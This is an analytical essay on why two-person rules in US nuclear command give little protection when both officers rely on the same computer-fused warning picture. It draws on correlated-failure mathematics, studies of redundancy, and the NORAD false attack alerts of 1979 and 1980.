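# When both officers see the same AI-produced information: common-mode failure in two-person rules

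## What is a two-person rule for, and what does it assume?

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in, or agree to, an act that neither may perform alone. Armed forces apply it most strictly to nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that one person may be corrupt, unstable or mistaken, and that a second person will probably notice and refuse to go along.

But suppose two officers are sitting at a missile-warning console when a computer that feeds it malfunctions. Their display shows missiles heading from an adversary's territory toward their own country, though no missiles exist. Both officers are loyal, rested and well trained. Each studies the display and concludes, without prompting from the other, that an attack has begun. The second officer adds nothing here, because everything she could have used to correct her colleague came from the same faulty source. Something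 similar happened in November 1979. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, the same false attack appeared simultaneously on screens at two US command centers.

### The official rule

The US military's two-person rule, set out in its joint doctrine for nuclear operations, *JP 3-72* (2020), requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must hold a clearance, have passed a reliability screening, and know the task. Each must also be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized actions pertaining to the task being performed."

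Under this definition, each person watches a task, such as opening a panel or handling a code. An incorrect action departs from the procedure for that task, and an unauthorized action is one that nobody with the authority to order it has ordered. The definition does not require either person to detect whether the reason for the task is sound, such as whether enemy missiles really are in the air.

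The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states the purpose more bluntly, saying that nobody acting alone should be able to do something wrong or forbidden to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Commanders mark out "no-lone zones," where two qualified people must be present during any task, and each team member must act at once to stop a wrong step. Being alone in the zone is a violation only if the person has the opportunity to tamper with or damage the weapon. For example, one member of a team of three or more may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, if nobody could reach the weapon from there and the others know where that person is. The Air Force later replaced this text with a broader instruction, *DAFI 91-101* (2020), which still requires individuals to follow the two-person concept.

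Officials screen the two people carefully and restrict who can be paired. The screening that the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the personnel file and an interview, and officials keep re-evaluating people after they start work. Under the 2013 Air Force instruction, two people with only interim certification could not form a team, and a guard controlling entry to a zone could not pair up with someone inside it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also keeps people off these teams if they have access to a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's protections. All of these restrictions concern who the two people are and what they might do, not where their information comes from.

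### From sensor to launch crew

The rule governs the last part of a long chain that starts with sensors. Satellites first detect a launch from the rocket's heat, and ground-based radars then confirm it and add further information. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer on nuclear warning and command systems, report that the US system generates an alert only when at least two different, independent sensor systems detect a possible threat. Specialists use the term dual phenomenology for confirming an attack with two sensor types that detect different physical effects, such as infrared heat and radar reflection.

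Computers at processing centers then match satellite detections with radar tracks, calculate trajectories and likely impact points, and filter out false alarms. They produce a fused picture, which is a single display or summary built from several sensors or sources. This picture goes to the command posts, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which is responsible for notifying national leaders of a missile attack on the continent.

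At this stage, people judge by conference call whether a warning is real. In the Cold War procedure described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon center opened a call with the other command posts. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. According to a White House notification table in the National Security Archive's collection, NORAD's detection of a possible attack leads to a "threat assessment conference." If NORAD's assessment is medium or high, that call immediately becomes a "missile attack conference," which brings in the president's national security adviser. In an earlier version of the missile attack conference, the National Security Archive recounts, the most senior participant decided whether the situation required the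 president.

An incident in March 1980 illustrates how routine the lower steps could be. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the national security adviser that sensors had detected launches from a site in the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual. But one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon center convened a threat assessment conference, and then ended it.

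Several people take part in such a call, and any of them might raise a doubt. Even so, this is not a two-key arrangement. In the published procedures the call moves up a level on NORAD's assessment, and there is no step at which two officers must separately certify that the attack is real. The vocabulary can mislead here. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, an essay on the warning procedures of US Strategic Command, mentions a "two-action reporting procedure" and cautions readers that the phrase does not refer to the two-person rule. (Much of the current system is classified, so there may be cross-checks that outsiders do not know about.)

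The president is above the command posts and alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of Strategic Command and others give recommendations, but the president does not need a second person's consent. The order then travels through the military command system to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

The two-person rule is most familiar from missile crews. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two certified officers to be on duty in each launch control center. Both must authenticate an execution order, or check that it is genuine, before starting a launch command. One may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake once the container holding the authentication materials is unlocked. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that the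 launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval.

Further protections guard against both officers going wrong together. A crew cannot launch unless someone outside sends it a code. In normal operations, at least two launch control centers must be able to monitor each missile in the squadron and block its launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the other crews a chance to notice and stop it.

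These checks test whether an order is genuine, but not whether the warning that prompted it was true, and the crew has no duty to find out. If a false warning misleads a president into issuing a valid order, the order passes every check, and a crew that carries it out has followed the rules exactly. The two officers with their keys are a very good safeguard against nuclear war without permission, but people often mistake them for the safeguard against nuclear war caused by an error.

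### Disloyalty, carelessness and false input

It helps, then, to ask separately what a second person does about a disloyal officer, a careless officer and a false input.

A two-person rule protects against a disloyal officer who wants to use, damage or steal a weapon without orders. The second person can refuse, intervene or raise the alarm, so the plot fails unless both are disloyal at once. This protection still works when both officers see the same screen. If one tries to launch without an order, the other can see that there is no order and refuse, whatever the radar shows. The exception is an insider who can tamper with the warning picture itself. He no longer needs to overpower or recruit his colleague, because the false picture will persuade her. In that case the pair fails because of a false input, which the disloyal officer has supplied.

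A second person helps guard against a careless officer, who might misread a code or skip a step on a checklist, as long as the two do not slip at the same point. Giving both people the same information weakens this protection but does not remove it. An attentive partner can still notice a skipped step, but a confusing display may lead both people to misread it in the same way. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less protection the second person adds.

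With a false input, both people may do their jobs perfectly and still be wrong. The official texts give little sign that the rule was meant for this. The Department of Defense builds its 2024 surety policy ("surety" covers the safety, security and control of the weapons) on four standards. They aim to prevent:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident;
- deliberate arming or launch, except under war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
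- inadvertent arming or launch;
- unauthorized access or actions, whether physical or digital.

If the president orders a launch because of a false warning, the launch falls under the exception in the standard on deliberate launch. It also does not meet the policy's definition of deliberate unauthorized use of a weapon system, which requires a lack of approval from proper command authority.

The rules tie the word "incorrect" to "the task being performed," and the crew's task is to authenticate and execute an order. Carrying out an authenticated order to launch at an enemy who has not attacked is therefore not "incorrect" in this sense, although it would be in ordinary English. This does not mean that the military ignores false warnings. *JP 3-72* lists "accurate" and "unambiguous" among the requirements for the nuclear command system as a whole. Checking whether a warning is true is the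 job of the sensors, the computers and the people on the conference call, and the two-person rule applies after they have finished.

### Independent people, shared information

A two-person rule assumes two kinds of independence. It assumes that the two people have separate minds and loyalties, and that neither can force the other to act. It also assumes that their information is independent, so that a fault in what one person is shown does not affect what the other is shown.

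Two officers can be independent of each other without having independent information, and the reverse is also possible. Officers in different cities, under different commanders and with no way to talk, are highly independent as people, but if they see copies of the same display, one computer fault can mislead them both. Two old friends at adjoining desks may influence each other a great deal, but if one reads satellite data and the other reads radar data, a fault in the satellite data does not by itself put false missiles on the radar. Screening and pairing rules address the independence of the people and cannot make their information independent.

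A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Nuclear warheads are designed to guard against this. Switches called stronglinks sit between the outside world and the parts that set off the weapon, and each opens only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses. The Department of Defense says modern safety requirements call for two independent stronglinks, typically with different patterns, so that if a flaw makes one fail, the other still protects the weapon. The signals also come from different sources. One represents human intent, and a person must enter it because the weapon may not store it. The other corresponds to the weapon's flight path, which an onboard sensing system detects. If both switches opened on the same pattern from the same source, a single stray or faulty signal could defeat both, so the second switch would add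 much less protection than an independent one.

Dual phenomenology applies similar thinking to sensors. A flaw that makes a satellite report heat where there is none should not also produce a radar echo. But a computer then merges the two streams into a fused picture, and any fault that enters at the merger or later reaches everyone who relies on that picture, however different the original sensors were. The NORAD director's calls to the sensor sites mattered partly because they bypassed the fused picture. The alternative to a fused picture is a direct sensor feed, meaning data that reach a user from a satellite or radar without passing through the system that merges the streams.

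There are still good reasons to build fused pictures. Comparing sensors by computer can remove false alarms that a single sensor would have let through, and nobody can work through a whole warning network's raw data in the few minutes of a missile's flight. Fusion may well make errors rarer, but everyone who looks at the fused picture is exposed to the same remaining errors.

Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available information, can make this worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, expects this bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. He also warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Two officers with this habit may both fail to check a radar feed that is available to them.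 Their agreement will then look like confirmation to whoever receives it, although neither officer has examined the evidence behind the machine's output.

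## How much does a second officer add when both see the same picture?

Imagine a rule that a missile warning goes forward only if two officers both accept it. What their agreement is worth depends on whether they tend to go wrong over the same alarms. Suppose each officer falsely accepts one false alarm in ten, where false acceptance means treating a false warning or a wrong target as genuine. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one officer's mistake gives no reason to expect the same mistake from the other. The chances then multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both accept only one false alarm in a hundred, and the second officer has removed 90% of the errors. (One in ten is a round number for illustration, not an estimate of how real warning officers perform.)

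Engineers do the same multiplication for machines. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If either of two such parts can do the job alone, the chance of losing both is 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement calculated without any testing. The calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the cloud. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault.

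The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a closer parallel to two officers at one display. According to Downer, the rocket's guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle and shut down, passing control to a backup. The backup was identical, so it produced the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later.

### Some false alarms are more convincing than others

Two officers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some false alarms are harder to recognize than others. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a randomly chosen officer trained for the post accepts a particular false alarm as real. θ is low for an alarm that shows one missile on an impossible path and high for one that looks exactly like the attack that officers have trained for.

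If the two officers judge separately, the chance that both accept a particular alarm is θ × θ. The overall chance is the average of θ² across all the false alarms that come up. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it is spread, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. So:

P(both accept) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer from simple multiplication. The second is the penalty for some false alarms being more convincing than others. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all false alarms are equally convincing.

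Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for computer programs. Designers of critical systems hoped to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Here θ is the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Eckhardt and Lee proved that such programs fail independently only if θ is the same for every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

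The gap is tiny there because 40% and 60% are close together. It becomes large when θ is very high for a few alarms and very low for the rest. Suppose one false alarm in ten is convincing (θ = 0.91) and the other nine are not (θ = 0.01). The mean is still 0.1, so each officer alone looks as reliable as before. The variance is 0.0729, and both officers accept 0.01 + 0.0729 = 0.0829, or 8.3%, of false alarms. The second officer therefore removes 17% of the errors, compared with the 90% expected if the officers erred independently.

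If 100 of 1,000 false alarms are convincing, one officer might accept 91 of those and 9 of the other 900. Requiring a second officer to agree would prevent nearly all of those 9 errors but only about 8 of the 91, so she helps least with the convincing alarms, which matter most. Adding more officers reduces errors slowly. If ten had to agree, all ten would still accept 3.9% of false alarms, compared with one in ten billion if their errors were independent.

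Eckhardt and Lee warn against treating a low error rate as a sign of independence, since independence depends on how often errors coincide. Two officers may rarely be wrong and still make nearly all their errors together.

The formula describes an average over random pairs, and a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs might fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. An officer who distrusts satellites and another who distrusts radar might also make a strong pair, but only if each can see which sensor a warning came from. Giving the officers different sources is one way to look for such pairs.

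### Twenty-seven programs that judged radar data

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) used a missile defense problem to test whether people who work separately make independent errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threat, and signal whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it could enter the experiment.

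Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

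The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs. One from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those, so it was useless as a check on the Virginia program. Chance alone would probably have produced no overlap. Other pairs failed together about as often as independence predicts. A program with 9,656 failures and another with 1,149 failed on the same input 15 times, against an expected 11. Separate work sometimes produced separate errors, but nobody could have known in advance which pairs would show this.

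The shared mistakes were subtle and concerned the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Experience did not always prevent shared mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

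Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application. They did not conclude that writing several versions is useless, only that it may provide less reliability than one would calculate by assuming independent failures. Each program produced 241 results per input, and one wrong intermediate value counted as a failure even if the launch decision was correct, so the figure of 1,255 is not a count of false launches.

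Still, the experiment left out one source of shared error that a warning center with a faulty display would have. The radar data were always as intended, and the programs failed together only because their programmers had misunderstood the same things. A fault in the data would have reached all 27 programs, including the six that never failed.

### Putting a number on the shared cause

Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, define β (beta) as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that when the shared cause strikes, every component fails. If p is the chance that one component fails, the chance that two fail together is roughly:

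P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

Suppose two officers each accept one false alarm in a hundred (p = 0.01), and a tenth of those errors come from a fault in the picture they share (β = 0.1). The chance that both accept a false alarm through separate errors is 0.009² = 0.000081. The shared fault adds 0.001, for a total of about 0.00108. If their errors were independent, the total would be 0.0001. A shared fault that causes only a tenth of each officer's errors therefore makes the pair fail nearly eleven times as often.

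The model also helps in deciding where to spend effort. If better training halves each officer's own errors, the joint figure falls from 0.00108 to 0.00102, a reduction of about 6%. If engineers instead halve the faults in the shared picture, it falls to 0.00058, a reduction of 46%. Training and screening act almost entirely on individual errors, which the second officer already guards against.

A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives realistic values of β for sensors as between 1% and 10%, though Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores look arbitrary. The earlier example, with its few very convincing alarms, corresponds to a β of about 83%, far above that range. But the sensor values are a doubtful guide here, because two officers reading one display share their main input and two separate sensors do not.

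The model is crude for large groups because it assumes that either one member fails or all of them do. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s handbook on risk assessment, nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced it with a more detailed model that also covers partial failures. For a group of two, however, the two models use the same parameters, so the simpler one works equally well for a pair of officers.

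### Would more officers help?

The classic argument for adding judges is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. By this reasoning, a warning center could make up for its officers' mediocre judgment by adding many more officers.

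Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object to the assumption that jurors' votes are independent given the truth. For this to hold, the truth must be the last thing that influences all the jurors in common. But in a courtroom, the defendant's guilt or innocence reaches the jurors only through a body of evidence that they all see. Their votes can be independent given that evidence, but not given only the truth, because misleading evidence pushes all of them the wrong way.

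Dietrich and List prove that in this model, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below certainty. If a fused picture is right 99 times in 100, a thousand officers who rely on it and read it perfectly will also be right 99 times in 100. They also prove that if the standard of "no reasonable doubt" is high enough, it may be impossible for a jury of any size to meet it. A commander who wants near-certainty before acting may be in the same position, and polling more people who have seen the same display will not change that.

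The alarms with θ = 0.91 run into the same ceiling. A majority of three officers accepts 9.8% of all false alarms, hardly better than the 10% that one officer accepts. As the panel grows, the figure tends toward 10%, since a large majority will believe every convincing alarm and reject every unconvincing one. (Requiring unanimity does better, as the ten officers did with 3.9%, but only because one chance dissenter is enough to stop the warning.)

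The ceiling applies to all the evidence the officers share, which may be more or less than what is on the screen. An officer who knows that technicians are working on the computer that night has evidence her colleague lacks, so she can correct him when a better reader of the same display could not.

### Can a second person make things worse?

In the cases discussed so far, the second officer has at worst added little. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra people can also do harm. He was writing about the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but much of his argument concerns backups in general.

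An added component can cause the whole system to fail. In an example about aircraft engines, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are fires or other events that destroy all the other engines too. If failures are rare and the plane can fly on one engine, a plane with two engines has about 0.8 times the crash risk of a plane with one, but a plane with three has about 1.2 times the risk. Similarly, each added guard might be an insider working for the attackers.

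People also differ from engines because they know they have a backup. They may make less effort when someone else shares the task, which Sagan calls "social shirking" and psychologists usually call social loafing. Experimenters have looked for this effect in pairs working with automation. A backup can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in January 1986, whose booster joint had two O-ring seals. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold affected both seals. Diane Vaughan, whose account Sagan disputes, attributes the decision to the procedures by which NASA had come to define acceptable risk.

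The replies mostly concern how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that no public data exist and that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn makes the reduction 15% proportional instead, and the force no longer becomes useless as it grows. With a 5% reduction, a growing force soon approaches full effectiveness. He adds that a site needs enough people before it can have a two-person rule at all, and that one traitor among twenty guards is much less dangerous than one among five.

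On Sagan's figures, a guard alone is 75% effective and each of two guards is only 60% effective. A second guard is still worth having if the two fail independently, because at least one then succeeds 84% of the time. But officers who see the same picture have very little room to become less careful. In the earlier example, a diligent officer accepts one false alarm in ten. If two officers' errors are independent, each can accept nearly 32% of false alarms before the pair does worse than one diligent officer. If the second instead accepts 83% of whatever the first accepts, as in the example with convincing alarms, the pair does worse once each officer's rate passes about 12%.

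Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, contends that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He separates failures that spread from one component to another, like an engine fire, from failures with a common external cause, like the ash cloud. A false picture on both officers' screens is the second kind. The second officer neither causes the fault nor adds to it, so Sagan's engine example does not apply to her. An argument that she makes matters worse has to rest on loafing, or on superiors who take more risks because they believe somebody has checked.

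*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force based on Sagan's hypotheses. Insider threats could make security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a reversal. Because the simulation takes its mechanisms from Sagan, it can check whether his argument is internally consistent, but not how strong those mechanisms are among real guards. Measuring guards' performance in mock attacks, as Bunn suggests, would come closer to showing their strength.

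### The cost of requiring agreement

A second officer who can stop a false alarm can also stop a real one. Suppose each officer wrongly rejects 5% of real alarms. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of real alarms, and the rule blocks the remaining 9.75%, so adding the second officer nearly doubles the number of missed attacks.

Correlation reduces this cost. Let r be the chance that an officer rejects a particular real alarm. The pair blocks an alarm if either officer rejects it, so:

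P(blocked) = 2 × 0.05 − (0.05² + variance of r) = 0.0975 − variance of r

The variance that made false alarms more dangerous now works in the pair's favor. If the officers always reject the same real alarms, the rule blocks only 5%, the same as one officer alone. These are the extremes:

| | False alarms accepted | Real alarms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 5% |
| Two officers, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% |
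| Two officers, identical errors | 10% | 5% |

Two officers who make identical errors are no better than one. Anything that makes them more independent, such as separate sources, will move the pair toward the middle row, where they accept fewer false alarms but block more real ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each kind of alarm occurs and how bad each mistake is. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes two conflicting demands on American nuclear forces. They must always be effective, even after a catastrophic attack, and they must never have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. An officer's veto helps meet the second demand but makes the first somewhat harder to meet.

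False alarms will usually far outnumber real attacks, which affects what a commander should conclude when both officers accept a warning. Suppose one warning in a thousand is real and the illustrative error rates are the same as before. One officer's acceptance raises the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to about 0.9%, and a second, independent acceptance raises it to about 8%. If a tenth of the false alarms are the convincing kind, the second acceptance raises it only to about 1.1%, so the commander learns almost nothing from asking the second officer.

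## What exposed the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980?

On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at NORAD displayed hundreds or thousands of nonexistent Soviet missiles on screens at American command posts. Officers recognized every one of these attacks as false, usually within minutes, and mostly by checking something other than the NORAD display. By the arithmetic above, a second officer looking at such a display should have added little to the judgment of the first.

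### Who could see which sensors

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June 1980 incidents for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a warning network with four main command posts. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

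The infrared satellites and PAVE PAWS, a radar system for detecting missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also analyzed these data and sent its results to the other three posts, so their duty officers had two separate displays of any submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD. The remaining sensors sent their data only to NORAD. They included the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which would detect intercontinental missiles some minutes after launch.

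If NORAD told SAC that the BMEWS radars had found 2,000 missiles, nobody at SAC could check the radar data directly. They could check the satellite data, which should have shown the same missiles launching several minutes earlier. Hart and Goldwater call dual phenomenology, the use of two types of sensor, a fundamental feature of the design. It also gave officers an expected order of events, so an attack that appeared on radar without an earlier launch detection was suspect.

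When staff at one post saw something threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call at one of three levels. Duty officers handled the lowest, the missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 of these for routine matters and another 78 for detections that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its participants could order first steps to help forces survive. Hart and Goldwater count four in 1979 and 1980. Two began when sensors detected real objects, and two began with faults at NORAD. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

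NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. It had kept no records of such faults before June 1980, so no one can check how officers usually dealt with them.

### A coherent attack on every screen

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. The fullest account is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom forwarded it to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, remarking in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president.

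In the first seconds, NORAD's screens showed a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The system automatically relayed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD's duty staff could not tell at first that the warning was false and began the procedures for a large attack. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference.

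Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. Brown attributes this to the system's redundancy and to the "direct paths of critical warning information from sensors to users." At NORAD, inconsistencies began to emerge after about a minute. The satellites had detected none of the launches on the display, and the radars had found no submarine missiles where the display showed more than 200. Both were working normally, which mattered because a broken satellite would also have detected no launches.

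According to Brown, the conference took less than six minutes from the first alarm to conclude that the threat was false. Nobody escalated the call to the level that would have included the president.

Other durations in circulation mostly measure different things. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, a short historical note, gives three minutes for the flow of test data into the operational system, and eight minutes from the first appearance of those data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. Brown's six minutes seem to end when the people on the call had reached a conclusion. A formal assessment could easily have come two minutes later, but that is a guess, because Brown does not say exactly when his six minutes end.

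NORAD launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's emergency airborne command post also took off, without him or the defense secretary. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear force. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), however, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes.

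Brown is probably right about this. He was writing to the president within two weeks of the event, and Wright's description of the bomber crews resembles what SAC did the following June. But Brown's version is somewhat at odds with his own explanation in June 1980 that the bombers' alert status must go up on any missile warning, however unlikely. By that rule, SAC should also have sent its crews to their planes the previous November.

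### The training tape and the phone call

The simulated attack came from software that was testing NORAD's new computer system, known as 427M, but nobody established how it reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, the NORAD commander, General Hartinger, admitted in a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or a combination of the two had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Wright repeats the story, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

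If the cause had been a wrong tape, a second person at the machine might have caught it. But the test program reached the live display by a route that investigators could not find afterwards, so it is much less clear what a second person could have watched for.

The official explanation did not satisfy the White House. Notes in the State Department's documentary volume *National Security Policy* quote Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, who called the account an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that this was a serious mistake and that he should have been told immediately. A few days earlier, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained that reportedly nobody had informed Carter or the defense secretary. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign.

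The most famous story about that November day may describe a different false alarm. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles. Odom then called back to say the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

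The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls on 9 November 1979, but the details fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. That false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the count on SAC's screen went from 200 to 2,020. Odom was listening to the conference call that night and described it as "eerie." He had also taken an alarming early-morning call in October 1979, the subject of the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so his account may combine events from two or three nights. Whichever night it was, Brzezinski held off calling the president because the other sensors had detected no attack.

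### The chip that wrote 2s

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages for transmission began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The false digits appeared in random parts of the message and went to random command posts.

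Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum dated 7 June. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the screen at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began looking for the fault.

On 3 June the trouble lasted half an hour. SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and within seconds the count jumped to 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller had nevertheless ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

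Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles that BMEWS had supposedly detected. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appeared, all supposedly landed already, although nothing had exploded.

By this time, according to Hart and Goldwater, everyone was convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference. The senators say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference triggers other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of it. The National Security Archive notes that officers had determined the warning was false before the aircraft took off, and that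 the aircraft stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

NORAD then installed a program to catch the error. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping the fault would recur and could be traced. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new program missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again.

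*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a log by a NORAD staff officer, records that the Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display and ended it two minutes later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC stood down only after seventeen. The White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, confirms that the matter did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office review, lists such a conference for 6 June, apparently in error.

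Random 2s among zeros can produce 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 of 6 June. Brown gives both of those numbers without explaining them. In July he told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this. Engineers still concluded that the chip was the cause, after several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins.

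### Three clues

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had recognized the June warnings as false from three observations:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The display from NORAD did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

According to the Department of Defense memorandum, duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because the first clue, the sensor indications, appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. They did not have to suspect the computer before looking for other evidence.

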